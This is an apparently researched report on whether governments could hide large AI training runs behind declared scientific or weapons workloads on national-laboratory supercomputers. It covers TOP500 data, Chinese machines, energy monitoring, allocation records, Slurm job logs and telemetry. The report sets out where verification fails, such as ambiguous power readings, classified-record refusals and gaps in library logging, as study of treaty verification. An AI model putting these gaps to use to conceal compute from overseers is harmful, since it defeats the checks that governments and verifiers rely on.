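# National-laboratory supercomputers as cover for large AI training runs

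## Scientific supercomputers, training runs and what would count as cover

A national-laboratory supercomputer is a very large computer that a government runs for scientific or weapons research. The biggest draw tens of megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small town, and some now train artificial-intelligence (AI) models as well as running scientific and weapons simulations. A state could use this overlap to evade any rule that would limit large AI training runs or require developers to report them. It could announce that its machine was simulating the climate, or the inside of a warhead, and train an AI model on it instead. The declared workload is what an operator tells outsiders the machine is doing, and the verifier is the outside party that checks whether the declaration is true.

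### The machines and their owners

The US Code describes a "Leadership System" as a computing system among the most advanced in the world, and "exascale" computing as computing near or above 10^18 operations per second. More loosely, a leadership-class machine is one of the largest supercomputers that any government runs for science or weapons research.

The US Department of Energy owns three of the top five supercomputers. Its Office of Science runs Frontier and Aurora and gives outside researchers time on both. El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. In Germany, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates JUPITER for EuroHPC, a European public body. China's LineShine first appeared in the ranking in June 2026, in first place.

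That ranking is the TOP500, published twice a year since 1993. It lists speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An exaflop is 10^18 FLOP. The latest edition, released on November 16, reported no change in the top ten since June (TOP500, 2026). The power figures below come from the June edition (TOP500, 2026).

| Rank, November 2026 | Machine | Site | Processors | Measured speed at 64 bits (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) |
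|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | LX2, a Chinese 304-core CPU | 2.198 | 42.2 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | AMD MI300A, CPU and GPU combined | 1.809 | 29.7 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | AMD EPYC CPUs, AMD MI250X GPUs | 1.353 | 24.6 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, Illinois | Intel Xeon Max CPUs, Intel Max GPUs | 1.012 | 38.7 |
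| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | NVIDIA GH200, CPU and GPU combined | 1.000 | 15.8 |

The power figures are less reliable than the speeds. LineShine's TOP500 entry uses a level 1 power measurement, the least demanding of three grades. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) also gives 42 megawatts for LineShine, but it gives 36 for El Capitan and 29 for Frontier, each about a fifth above the TOP500 figure. The two sources may include different equipment, or one may give a peak and the other an average. A verifier comparing a meter reading with El Capitan's normal draw would first have to establish which figure is normal.

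Most of the work on these machines is simulation. According to Dongarra, a model of the whole Earth at one-kilometre detail, coupling atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, runs on LineShine at about one simulated year per day. OLCF (2026), the facility that runs Frontier, announced a 2026 award to the astrophysicist Brant Robertson for a study of the thin gas between galaxies. Fusion researchers compute the electromagnetic fields inside a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* includes the stewardship of nuclear weapons in the traditional work of such machines, though the laboratories publish much less about it. Materials scientists are also heavy users. The calculations for the 2026 paper *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions*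 ran on Frontier and its predecessor, Summit. According to the paper, Frontier has 9,856 nodes, or servers, each with a 64-core CPU and four accelerators.

Facilities award and charge computing time in node-hours (one node for one hour). INCITE (2026), the competition through which the Department of Energy awards much of the time on its open machines, granted the physicist Gaute Hagen 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier and 1,200,000 on Aurora to study atomic nuclei. A million node-hours is equivalent to using the whole Frontier machine for a little over four days.

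Each award creates an allocation record, which lists the project's node-hours and their stated purpose. When the project's programs run, the scheduler adds an entry to the job log with the account, project, nodes, start and end times, and exit state. Sensors also provide telemetry, which consists of continuous readings such as power, temperature and processor use.

### The Chinese machines outside the table

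Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems on the November list and 163 American ones. These counts understate China's share because submission is voluntary, and The Next Platform noted before LineShine's debut that China's national laboratories boycotted the list. At least two more machines of this class exist, and outsiders know them mainly through scientific papers.

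The newest Sunway, which some sources call OceanLight or OceanLite, has 107,520 single-processor nodes and a theoretical peak of 1.5 exaflop/s at 64-bit precision, according to *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives 102,400 nodes instead. The *New Sunway* entry on Glenn's Digital Garden, a specialist's reference site, lists 107,250 and 107,136 as well as 107,520, and marks the location, Qingdao, with a "maybe". The operator has not disclosed an official benchmark result or a power figure. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, a trade-press article, cites an anonymous source for a March 2021 test in which the machine reached 1.05 exaflop/s at about 35 megawatts.

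Tianhe-3's specifications are less clear. Han and colleagues give it more than 110,000 nodes, 11.5 teraflop/s (trillion FLOP per second) for each node's processor and a peak of 1.6 exaflop/s, but that peak would require about 140,000 nodes. *Tianhe-3* (2026), from Glenn's Digital Garden, treats it as the same machine as Tianhe Xingyi, which the Guangzhou centre unveiled in December 2023, and lists the number of processors as unknown. Data Center Dynamics described them as separate systems when it reported the unveiling. Neither the measured speed nor the power use has been disclosed. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) gives the Tianhe processor's efficiency as 45.4 billion FLOP per second per watt, so the processors alone would need roughly 35 megawatts at 1.6 exaflop/s.

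China may have an even newer machine. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a fusion-simulation paper, describes its test system only as "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer", with eight GPUs in every node. That design doesn't match LineShine, Sunway or Tianhe-3. For a verifier, not knowing which machine this is matters more than a missing power figure, because nobody can check a declaration about a machine without knowing its name, site and size.

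### Training and simulation, step by step

A training run is the continuous computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model produces. There are often hundreds of billions of them. Using the finished model is called inference. A frontier training run is as large as those that produced the strongest current models. The term is unrelated to Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

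For a language model, the run repeats one cycle a great many times. It begins with the forward pass: each group of processors takes its own batch of text, puts it through the model, and gets a prediction of what comes next together with a measure of the error. The backward pass works from that error back through the layers of the model and yields a gradient, which gives for every parameter how a small change would raise or lower the error. Because the groups worked on different text, their gradients differ, so the processors exchange results and average them. Then comes the update, which moves every parameter a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

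new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move. After the update the next batch goes in.

A simulation of weather or plasma is also a loop. The program cuts space into cells and gives each processor a block of them. From the laws of physics it works out how fast temperature, pressure or velocity is changing in each cell, swaps values along the edges of the blocks, and moves the whole system forward by one short time step:

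new state = old state + time step × rate of change

The two formulas have the same shape because plain gradient descent is the simplest time-stepping method, applied to an error instead of a physical law. Both programs occupy thousands of nodes for long periods and save their state to disk from time to time in case of a crash.

Training runs and scientific simulations differ in their arithmetic and in the traffic between processors. Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and its averaging step combines results from all the groups of processors. Many simulations do only a few operations on each number they fetch from memory, and they communicate mainly between neighbouring blocks. Two benchmarks show how much the difference in arithmetic matters. The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a program that solves one huge set of linear equations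 and, like training, relies heavily on matrix multiplication. A companion test, HPCG, imitates the memory-heavy pattern of real applications. LineShine leads on both, but its HPCG score, which TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives as 22 petaflop/s, is one per cent of its Linpack score.

The contrast holds for traditional simulations, but a shrinking share of new simulations are traditional. Han and colleagues simulate the ageing of steel in nuclear reactor vessels with a neural network that chooses which atom moves next. They trained the network beforehand on single GPUs, and its inference takes up most of the running time on the supercomputer. An operator who declared that job as materials simulation would be telling the truth, although most of the arithmetic would be for a neural network. LineShine's users also train models on the supercomputer itself. Dongarra lists among its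 applications the exascale training of billion-parameter models of the forces between atoms.

### Precision and the size of a run

FLOP totals measure the size of a run, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a machine. LineShine's Linpack test solved a system of linear equations with 37.6 million unknowns. Solving for n unknowns this way takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, so the test took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP and, at the measured speed, lasted about four and a half hours. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 170 times as many as LineShine's test.

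Two jobs with the same total number of operations can still differ in precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds about three. Simulations often need 64 bits because each step starts from the rounded result of the step before, so small errors can grow. One turbulence simulation on LineShine ran for 1.5 million steps; according to Dongarra, its programmers stored the data at 32 bits and used 64 for the critical calculations. For most of AI training, 16 bits or fewer are enough, because the gradient is already an estimate from a sample of text and rounding adds little to its error.

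Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second, though how many more depends on its design. Sunway's processor is four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, according to figures in Glenn's Digital Garden, and many GPUs have special matrix units that make the gap much larger. The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to AI speed. LineShine ranks first on that list but fourth in the mixed-precision results in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

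### Electricity as a clue

A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of processors working together for weeks or months, and its power use rises with the number of processors. According to Dongarra, a LineShine processor draws 690 watts at full speed. The machine has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, so the processors account for about 31 of its 42 megawatts. An operator can hide a model far more easily than the substation and cooling plant that such a load requires. So when a building with no known purpose starts to draw 40 megawatts day and night, training is one of the first explanations to consider, along with commercial inference and cryptocurrency mining.

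At a national laboratory, the same power reading is very weak evidence of a hidden training run, because the laboratory already has an innocent explanation for it. The machine is publicly known and has a scientific programme, it drew the same power last year, and nobody had to build anything new.

### User-level and operator-level concealment

A declared workload is cover if it is false or incomplete and so hides a training run that the rule would limit or require someone to report. A lot of AI work at laboratories doesn't meet that definition. INCITE (2025) openly awarded 770,000 node-hours on Aurora to AuroraGPT, a large model for science, and a verifier could learn the purpose from the announcement. A government that refuses to say what a weapons supercomputer is doing hasn't made a false declaration either, though the verifier knows no more than if it had.

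It matters greatly who is deceiving whom. Suppose a university group wins 500,000 node-hours on Frontier for combustion research and spends them training a language model for a start-up. This is user-level concealment, in which a user hides the real purpose of a job from the facility. As the victim, the facility has strong reason to investigate, and it holds records that the user cannot easily alter. The award also limits the misuse to the equivalent of about two days on the whole machine.

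In operator-level concealment, the facility or its government hides the real purpose of the computing from outsiders. For example, a government could tell a verifier that its weapons laboratory will spend three months on warhead physics, then order the staff to train a model instead. The people hiding the training run can use the whole machine, and they keep the records. Evidence that a facility can catch a dishonest user therefore does not show that a verifier could catch the facility itself.

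These facts support three views of the danger, each more convincing for one kind of concealment than for the other. The first is that the cover could work, because a laboratory already has the processors, the power supply and a plausible reason, sometimes a secret one, for using them. The second is that the facility's own records would expose a long training run, because it leaves traces in allocation records, job logs and telemetry that do not fit the declared science. The third is that nobody would need the cover, because governments can train models openly at their laboratories, or train them somewhere better suited to the work.

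## The case that scientific work could hide a training run

The argument that a national laboratory could hide a large AI training run starts with its electricity use, which already has an innocent explanation. The laboratory also has a guarded site, routinely runs very large jobs, and has the hardware and staff for a training run.

### From an expected load to a usable cover

A scientific label can hide a sudden expansion as well as a steady load. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes a cluster in Zhengzhou of 60,000 AI processors dedicated to "AI for Science". Chik reports in *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months* that the number of processors had doubled in two months.

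Security at such sites also predates any concern about AI. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) describes a rare exception to the ban on electronics in El Capitan's machine room, when a reporter took a phone inside on the day of the machine's dedication. A laboratory that turned visitors away during a secret training run would be following its usual rules.

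A single job that filled the machine would not look strange either. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) reports a simulation of skyrmions, tiny whirls of magnetism in a crystal, on 12.45 million of LineShine's 13.79 million cores. Dongarra describes a search for drug molecules that used the same number of cores for 22.6 hours. But a frontier training run lasts weeks or months, much longer than these jobs, which weakens the argument. An operator would have to declare a long campaign of calculations, which is believable in some fields. LineShine's turbulence researchers, for example, had finished one long simulation by June and were already running a more demanding one.

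The hardware can train models of some size. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports training on LineShine with PyTorch, a software library that AI companies also use. American weapons laboratories are also buying the kind of hardware AI companies use. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced two machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, built on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform and due in 2027 and 2028.

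Laboratory staff who can spread a simulation over 20,000 nodes and restart it after a crash have much of the skill that a large training run requires, though they may know little about preparing text or tuning a language model. Some laboratories are now building that knowledge. In June 2026 Livermore brought into service a smaller cluster, Lynx, which will do some classified work. A laboratory representative told Nextgov/FCW that simulation will be the cluster's "bread and butter", but that staff are also working out how to use AI "and all its different flavors" (*Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*, 2026).

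An operator hiding a training run this way might not have to lie. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) listed AI assistants trained on classified data among El Capitan's intended uses. A declaration of "weapons research, including AI" would be accurate for that machine whether AI took up one per cent or ninety per cent of its time, so a verifier could not use it to work out the size of the largest training run.

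### What Livermore still publishes about El Capitan

Livermore unveiled El Capitan in November 2024. A month later, senior officials told reporters that it would enter the classified network in mid-March 2025 (Salem, 2024, *Wrap up*). This is a normal step for a weapons computer. Sequoia, an earlier Livermore machine, also moved to classified work, according to *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*.

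The laboratory continued to write about El Capitan after the planned date. In August 2025 NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) reported that Livermore was using it for urgent simulations. In November 2025 the TOP500 listed a new Linpack score for the machine, 1.809 exaflop/s, up from 1.742, and insideHPC's *TOP500* reported that it had also taken first place on HPCG. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes it as a tool for modelling weapons in fine detail and estimating the uncertainty in their performance. The laboratory has also named two of the warheads concerned, the W87-1 and the W93.

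An outsider therefore knows where El Capitan is, what it is made of, how fast it runs and what it is for. The details of individual jobs are secret, including which program ran, for how long, on what data and with what result. Even routine details could help a rival. A month of unplanned calculations on one warhead, for example, might suggest that its designers had found a fault. For the open machines, INCITE publishes its awards project by project, so an outsider can at least compare the announced science with the papers that follow, which isn't possible for classified work.

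This secrecy creates the hardest problem for a verifier. Suppose the United States declared three months of warhead calculations on El Capitan and the verifier asked for proof. An honest laboratory would refuse to hand over the job records because they contain weapons secrets. A laboratory that was training a model would also refuse and give the same reason, so the refusal would not help the verifier tell them apart.

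### China's absence from the TOP500 and LineShine's debut

China's long absence from the top of the TOP500 might suggest that a state can hide an entire supercomputer, though accounts differ on when the absence began. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China’s New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates it to 2017, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that China submitted machines until 2023. Between those years, the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* quoted a Chinese scientist who said submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States.

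China never withdrew from the TOP500 completely. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* counted 134 Chinese systems on the list in June 2023 and 63 in November 2024, none of them close to exascale. China's own Top 100 also left out its exascale machines. Both sides link the secrecy to US action. Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, said in 2024 that China had faster machines than the leading American ones but feared tougher US action if it showed them off, according to Asia Financial. *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, blamed American measures for the secrecy.

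LineShine then went straight to first place in June 2026. TOP500 called it "previously unlisted", which is accurate, but it was not unannounced. The Shenzhen centre had presented it at a conference on April 24, and the public trail goes back years further:

- Chinese state media reported in 2018 that the company Sugon had completed an exascale prototype for the Shenzhen centre, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. LineShine has a different builder, but the ambition was public.
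- In June 2023 the city issued a planning permit for the centre's upgrade, the Shenzhen government's *建设工程规划许可证* (2023). It gives the plot, a floor area of 116,815 square metres and a height of 79.9 metres, and it obliges the builder to display the permit on the site.
- The city's computing plan for 2024 and 2025, the Shenzhen government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, set a target of 2 exaflop/s of 64-bit supercomputing by 2025.
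- In January 2026 the physics paper *Matrix-PIC* (2026) described tests on an "LS pilot system" with two LX2 processors in each node, the same arrangement as LineShine's.

Outsiders still misread the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China announces CPU-only exascale supercomputer with 47,000 homemade processors* covered the April conference and reported that the machine had not been built and was unlikely to be running even in five years. The TOP500 entry, however, gives 2025 as its installation year. *Breaking the Training Barrier* reported measurements on 20,480 of its nodes that same April, and TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) described it as deployed on May 18. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted the machine, but not by the machine itself.

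This is a weak test of whether outsiders could detect a 42-megawatt machine. The city wasn't hiding the building, so the episode cannot show whether satellites or grid data would have found it. The power figure came afterwards, from the TOP500 entry. Confirmation came partly from an invited visit. World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reports that Dongarra inspected LineShine in Shenzhen shortly before the list appeared. He could confirm that the machine was real and fast, but not what it would be computing in August.

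Other Chinese machines are harder to identify. *Breaking the Training Barrier* also used the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, about 45,000 in total. The paper's hardware description does not give the machine's location. It may be the unnamed machine in *TokaGLINT*, which also has eight GPUs per node. It is not among the five exascale systems on the TOP500, which the Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it’s China, not the U.S* (2026) describes as the only "publicly verified" ones.

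### Civilian centres on the US Entity List

The United States has accused civilian supercomputing centres in China of serving weapons programmes. This is the closest precedent for the feared deception, though it runs in the opposite direction. The accusations were made through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, published its reasons in three Federal Register documents: *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

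| Year | Organisations added | Published reason | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | The university used American parts in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| 2019 | Sugon, three of its affiliates and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Sugon had acknowledged military users; a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute | Presumption of denial |
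| 2021 | Centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip organisations | Support for military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The 2021 entry for the Shenzhen centre includes the alias Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the TOP500 lists as LineShine's manufacturer. LineShine, the top machine on the TOP500, therefore stands in a centre that the US government had already accused of supporting military work. Janes reported that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, responded to the 2021 listing by rejecting what he called American suppression.

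These cases partly support the cover argument. The machines are publicly known and have ordinary scientific users, and the US government believed that some of the computing served another purpose. But a listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", and the published reasons for 2015 and 2021 do not identify any weapons calculation by date, program or node count. The 2021 rule also uses "and/or", so it does not specify which centre supported which activity. Even proof of weapons work would not show that a centre's scientific programme was a pretence, because a centre can do both astronomy and weapons physics in the same week.

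The bureau was more specific about purchasing, writing in 2019 that the defence university had bought goods under another name and at four addresses missing from its original listing. That is documented concealment of equipment orders, not of computing. If fear of sanctions explains China's withdrawal from the TOP500, the listings also made verification harder, because the United States, by acting on suspicion, gave the centres a reason to publish less.

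### Energy monitoring and its false alarms

A verifier without access to a site might monitor its electricity use. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. Energy monitoring is one of five that a state could use without the suspect's permission. The verifier either obtains electricity grid data by espionage or installs measuring devices, then estimates FLOP from the energy used. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse readings may reveal only large violations, and that detecting an unauthorised training run may require more precise methods.

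LineShine's benchmark results show how loose the conversion from electricity use to computation can be. At 42.2 megawatts, the machine would use about 30 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month. Over that month it would perform 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP at its Linpack speed, 2.1 × 10^25 at the speed of its mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work, and only 5.7 × 10^22 at its HPCG speed. If it drew the same power in all three cases, one electricity bill would be compatible with totals that differ by a factor of 360. If a treaty set its limit at 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size that Wasil and colleagues give for the largest training runs of 2024, the same bill could reflect twice the limit or less than one per cent of it.

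False alarms follow directly. An alarm set at 30 megawatts would go off whenever LineShine or Aurora ran near full load, which is what their owners bought them to do. The rule for updating odds makes the problem exact:

odds of training after the reading = odds before × (chance of the reading if training ÷ chance of the reading if simulating)

High power use is strong evidence of a hidden training run in an unexplained building, but almost no evidence in a supercomputer that draws 40 megawatts whether or not it is hosting one. A verifier who initially put the chance of a hidden run at one in a hundred should still put it at about one in a hundred after seeing the power reading. Lowering the alarm threshold would only produce more alarms. The pattern of power use from second to second might be more informative than the total, but this needs to be tested.

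The other methods that need no permission have a similar gap. Satellite images, customs data and financial records can reveal a building or a purchase, but a national laboratory has an innocent explanation for both. Of the five methods, only whistleblowers could report directly on what a known machine was computing. Wasil and colleagues caution that a determined government might keep its employees from reaching the verifier.

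### Hiding a site and hiding a use

The main objection to the cover argument is that much of its evidence concerns hiding a machine rather than hiding how it is used. When China kept its exascale machines off the TOP500, it withheld their speed and power use and sometimes left their location unclear. A government training a model on El Capitan would be hiding one use of a machine whose location and speed are public. Keeping a machine off a voluntary list is weak evidence that a government could hide months of computing on a machine under observation.

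When a site is known, the verifier can establish the machine's normal power draw, ask for its job logs, or demand an inspection. A hidden training run would also displace scientific work. Dongarra counts entries based on LineShine from 14 research teams for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards for scientific supercomputing. If the centre gave the whole machine to a language model for three months, groups like these would lose their time on it, and many people outside the government would know that something had changed. Using a smaller share of the machine would disturb fewer users, but the run would take longer.

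This objection seriously weakens the idea that an open scientific centre could serve as cover. It applies less to a weapons laboratory, where the displaced users have security clearances and the missing results would never have appeared in a journal. The training run would still delay warhead work, but outsiders could not see the delay. If a government refused access to a classified machine, the laboratory's own staff would be best placed to contradict a false declaration, and the records they keep would be the best evidence.

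## The case that allocation records and job logs would expose it

A project has to describe its work in detail before it can use much of an open-science supercomputer, and the facility then records what the project runs. A climate group that secretly trained a language model would have to explain why it had not run the code, stored the data or published the results described in its application.

### From proposal to award

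A climate group that wants time on Frontier in 2027 has three ways to get it. INCITE will award up to 60 per cent of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. A second Department of Energy competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), gets 10 to 30 per cent of each machine in its 2026–27 round, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). If the same range holds in 2027, 10 to 30 per cent will remain for awards at the facility director's discretion. Applicants often use these awards to test a code before competing for more time.

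INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* call for the software libraries, programming languages and numerical methods the project will use, and the amount of data it will read and write. A table of milestones must give the application, node-hours, storage, and start and end dates for each stage. Applicants must also show how fast their code runs as they add nodes, using measurements from the code they intend to run, not a related one. They must justify any need for more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of temporary storage.

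Panels of outside experts, one for each discipline, then spend four months assessing the science, while facility staff check that the code is ready for the machine. For 2026, OLCF reported 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne, and the programme accepted 75 projects. A false climate proposal would have to convince both climate scientists and the engineers who know the machine. But a genuine climate group could pass the review honestly and misuse the time afterwards.

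The public INCITE list for 2026 includes a climate project led by Aaron Donahue of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 1,000,000 node-hours on Aurora and 600,000 on Frontier. His team will run SCREAM, a global atmosphere model, at a resolution of 200 metres over the continental United States. These details are specific enough for an outsider to look for the results a year or two later.

### From account to publication

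Members of an approved project receive personal accounts linked to it. When they submit a job, they tell the scheduler how many nodes they want, for how long, and which project to charge. The job waits in a queue until enough nodes are free. Investigators report progress every quarter and acknowledge the award in their papers. Teams that have held an INCITE award must list the resulting publications when they reapply, so a project with no results would have trouble getting more time.

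| Step | What someone writes down | Who sees it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Science, code, libraries, storage, milestones | Reviewers and facility staff | Usually nothing |
| Award | Title, investigators, machine, node-hours, summary | Everyone | All of it |
| Account | User's identity and project | Facility staff | Names of the lead investigators |
| Job | Account, project, nodes, times, exit state | Facility staff and the user | Occasional research datasets |
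| Telemetry | Power, temperature, processor use | Facility staff | Results of published studies |
| Quarterly report | Progress, node-hours used, problems | Facility and programme managers | Selected highlights |
| Publication | Methods and results | Everyone | All of it |

Outsiders can therefore see a project's stated purpose and published result, but very little of the computing in between. Facility staff can see all of it, but they seldom have a reason to compare a project's proposal with its jobs in detail.

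### Inside the job log

Frontier, like many large research computers, schedules jobs with Slurm. Besides the basic fields, Slurm's log records the time requested for each job and can keep the job's name, its working directory and the command that submitted it. A file path or script name can reveal a lot about a job, but the user chooses both.

Other tools record what a program does while it runs. The fullest public account of these tools is old. *Final Report Workload Analysis of Blue Waters (ACI 1650758)* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2017) combines seven kinds of record to study 4.5 million jobs that ran between 2013 and 2016 on Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

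| Record | Contents | Coverage on Blue Waters |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting log | Run time, project charged, nodes, exit code | All jobs, with some gaps about nodes in 2013 |
| Launch log | Location of the program file, number of nodes, layout on the processors | About 99% of node-hours |
| LDMS | Memory, network traffic, file traffic and GPU use, every minute | From March 2014; GPUs from January 2015, with a gap of several months |
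| Hardware counters | Clock ticks, instructions, floating-point operations | From September 2015, unreliable until January 2016 |
| ALTD | Software libraries linked into the program | Complete for 51% of node-hours in 2014–15, partial for another 31% |
| XALT, its successor | The same | 4% of node-hours from November 2015 |
| Darshan | Bytes read and written, files opened, some file formats | 26% of node-hours after January 2015 |

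The hardware counters are especially useful to a verifier because they count arithmetic operations, and a rule on training runs would probably set its limit in FLOP. The library records are less useful. ALTD and XALT could not detect libraries that a program loads after it starts, which is common in programs written in Python, the language of most AI software. ALTD also cut off long entries. Only 0.004 per cent of jobs running NAMD, a widely used molecular simulation program, had a complete entry showing a Fourier transform library, although NAMD relies on Fourier transforms. Jones and colleagues warn that a reader could wrongly conclude that most NAMD jobs did not use such a library.

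These gaps are a decade old, and a newer machine may record far more. They still matter to a verifier because a job with no library record might be the hidden training run. Facilities installed the tools to make programs run better, and missing data did little harm to that purpose.

On Blue Waters' ordinary processors, the largest 3 per cent of jobs used 90 per cent of the node-hours. An inspector looking for a large training run could therefore ignore most of the log and examine the biggest jobs closely. Analysing all the records, about 95 terabytes, took more than 35,000 node-hours on Blue Waters itself.

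Simakov, White and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* that XDMoD, the software that organised these records, was originally built to allow independent audits of a network of machines funded by the US National Science Foundation. University, government and industrial centres later adopted it. It can break down computing time by person, project, institution and field, and it gathers performance data without requiring users to change their programs. It is good at measuring how much a project used. For example, of 13,226 allocations made between 2011 and 2016, 4,688 had gone completely unused.

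Job accounting is less good at showing what the computing time was for. On Blue Waters, the audit software XDMoD took a job's field of science from the project's allocation record. If a climate project trained a language model, XDMoD would count the job as climate research. An auditor needs an independent measurement to check the label, because it is based only on what the project declared.

### Power and job records on Frontier

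Frontier's staff have made such measurements to find out how much electricity the machine could save. In *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale*, Karimi, Maiterth and colleagues (2024) took three months of power readings from every node, averaged over 15-second intervals, and matched them to the scheduler's log by node and time. This gave them the power use of each GPU during each job.

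They then ran test programs to learn what the readings meant. A GPU drew about 90 watts when idle, 380 when running a program that mainly moved data, 420 when doing almost nothing but arithmetic, and 540 when both its memory and arithmetic units were busy. They used these results to divide all GPU time on Frontier into four power ranges.

| Power per GPU | Likely activity | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
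| Up to 200 W | Waiting for data, the network or storage | 29.8% |
| 200–420 W | Work limited by memory | 49.5% |
| 420–560 W | Work limited by arithmetic | 19.5% |
| Above 560 W | Short bursts above the normal limit | 1.1% |

Karimi and colleagues also sorted the jobs by science domain. In some domains nearly all the jobs drew high power, in others nearly all drew low power, and in a few the jobs covered several ranges. A facility would have reason to question a job that departed from its domain's steady pattern, but the same job would look ordinary in a mixed domain. They took the domain from the first letters of the project's identifier, so they too relied on the declared purpose. They caution that power readings alone cannot separate all the operations a GPU performs. Their work shows that a facility can link power to projects across a whole leadership-class machine, but they did not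 try to find mislabelled jobs and so give no detection rate.

A second study, *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026), describes normal use from the records of 331,640 Frontier jobs in 2024, about 900 a day. All belonged to INCITE or ALCC projects and used more than one node. Jobs on such machines usually have a limit of 12 or 24 hours, and on average these ran for 46 per cent of the time their users had requested. The researchers put the job data in a public repository, so an outsider can study the jobs' size, requested time and actual run time, although these figures do not reveal a job's purpose.

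To calculate how much computing time Frontier loses to breakdowns, Graziani and colleagues estimate that a node fails about once in every 50,000 node-hours. Jobs limit the loss by checkpointing, or saving their state to disk. If every job checkpointed at the best interval, about 96 per cent of the machine's time would go to useful computing.

The study also points out two weaknesses in the records. The exit state can be misleading, because it depends on how the user wrote the script that started the job. The best evidence of what went wrong is often in the program's own output files, which research teams do not necessarily share with the facility. An investigator checking what a job really computed would want those same files.

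### A trillion-parameter run declared as climate simulation

Training a trillion-parameter model on Frontier would take roughly 68 million node-hours at the share of peak speed that large training runs can achieve. Suppose a project declared all of those hours as climate simulation.

The size of the request would expose the training run before any job started. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, according to both Frontier studies, so it can supply at most 82 million node-hours in a year. The run would take more than four-fifths of that, or about ten months of the whole machine, and would exceed INCITE's entire 60 per cent share of 49 million. It would need almost 50 times as much as a 2026 award of 1.4 million node-hours on Frontier for a study of materials that imitate living tissue, and 113 times as much as Donahue's climate project has there. INCITE expects most awards for 2027 to be between 500,000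 and 2 million node-hours and wants an explicit explanation for anything larger.

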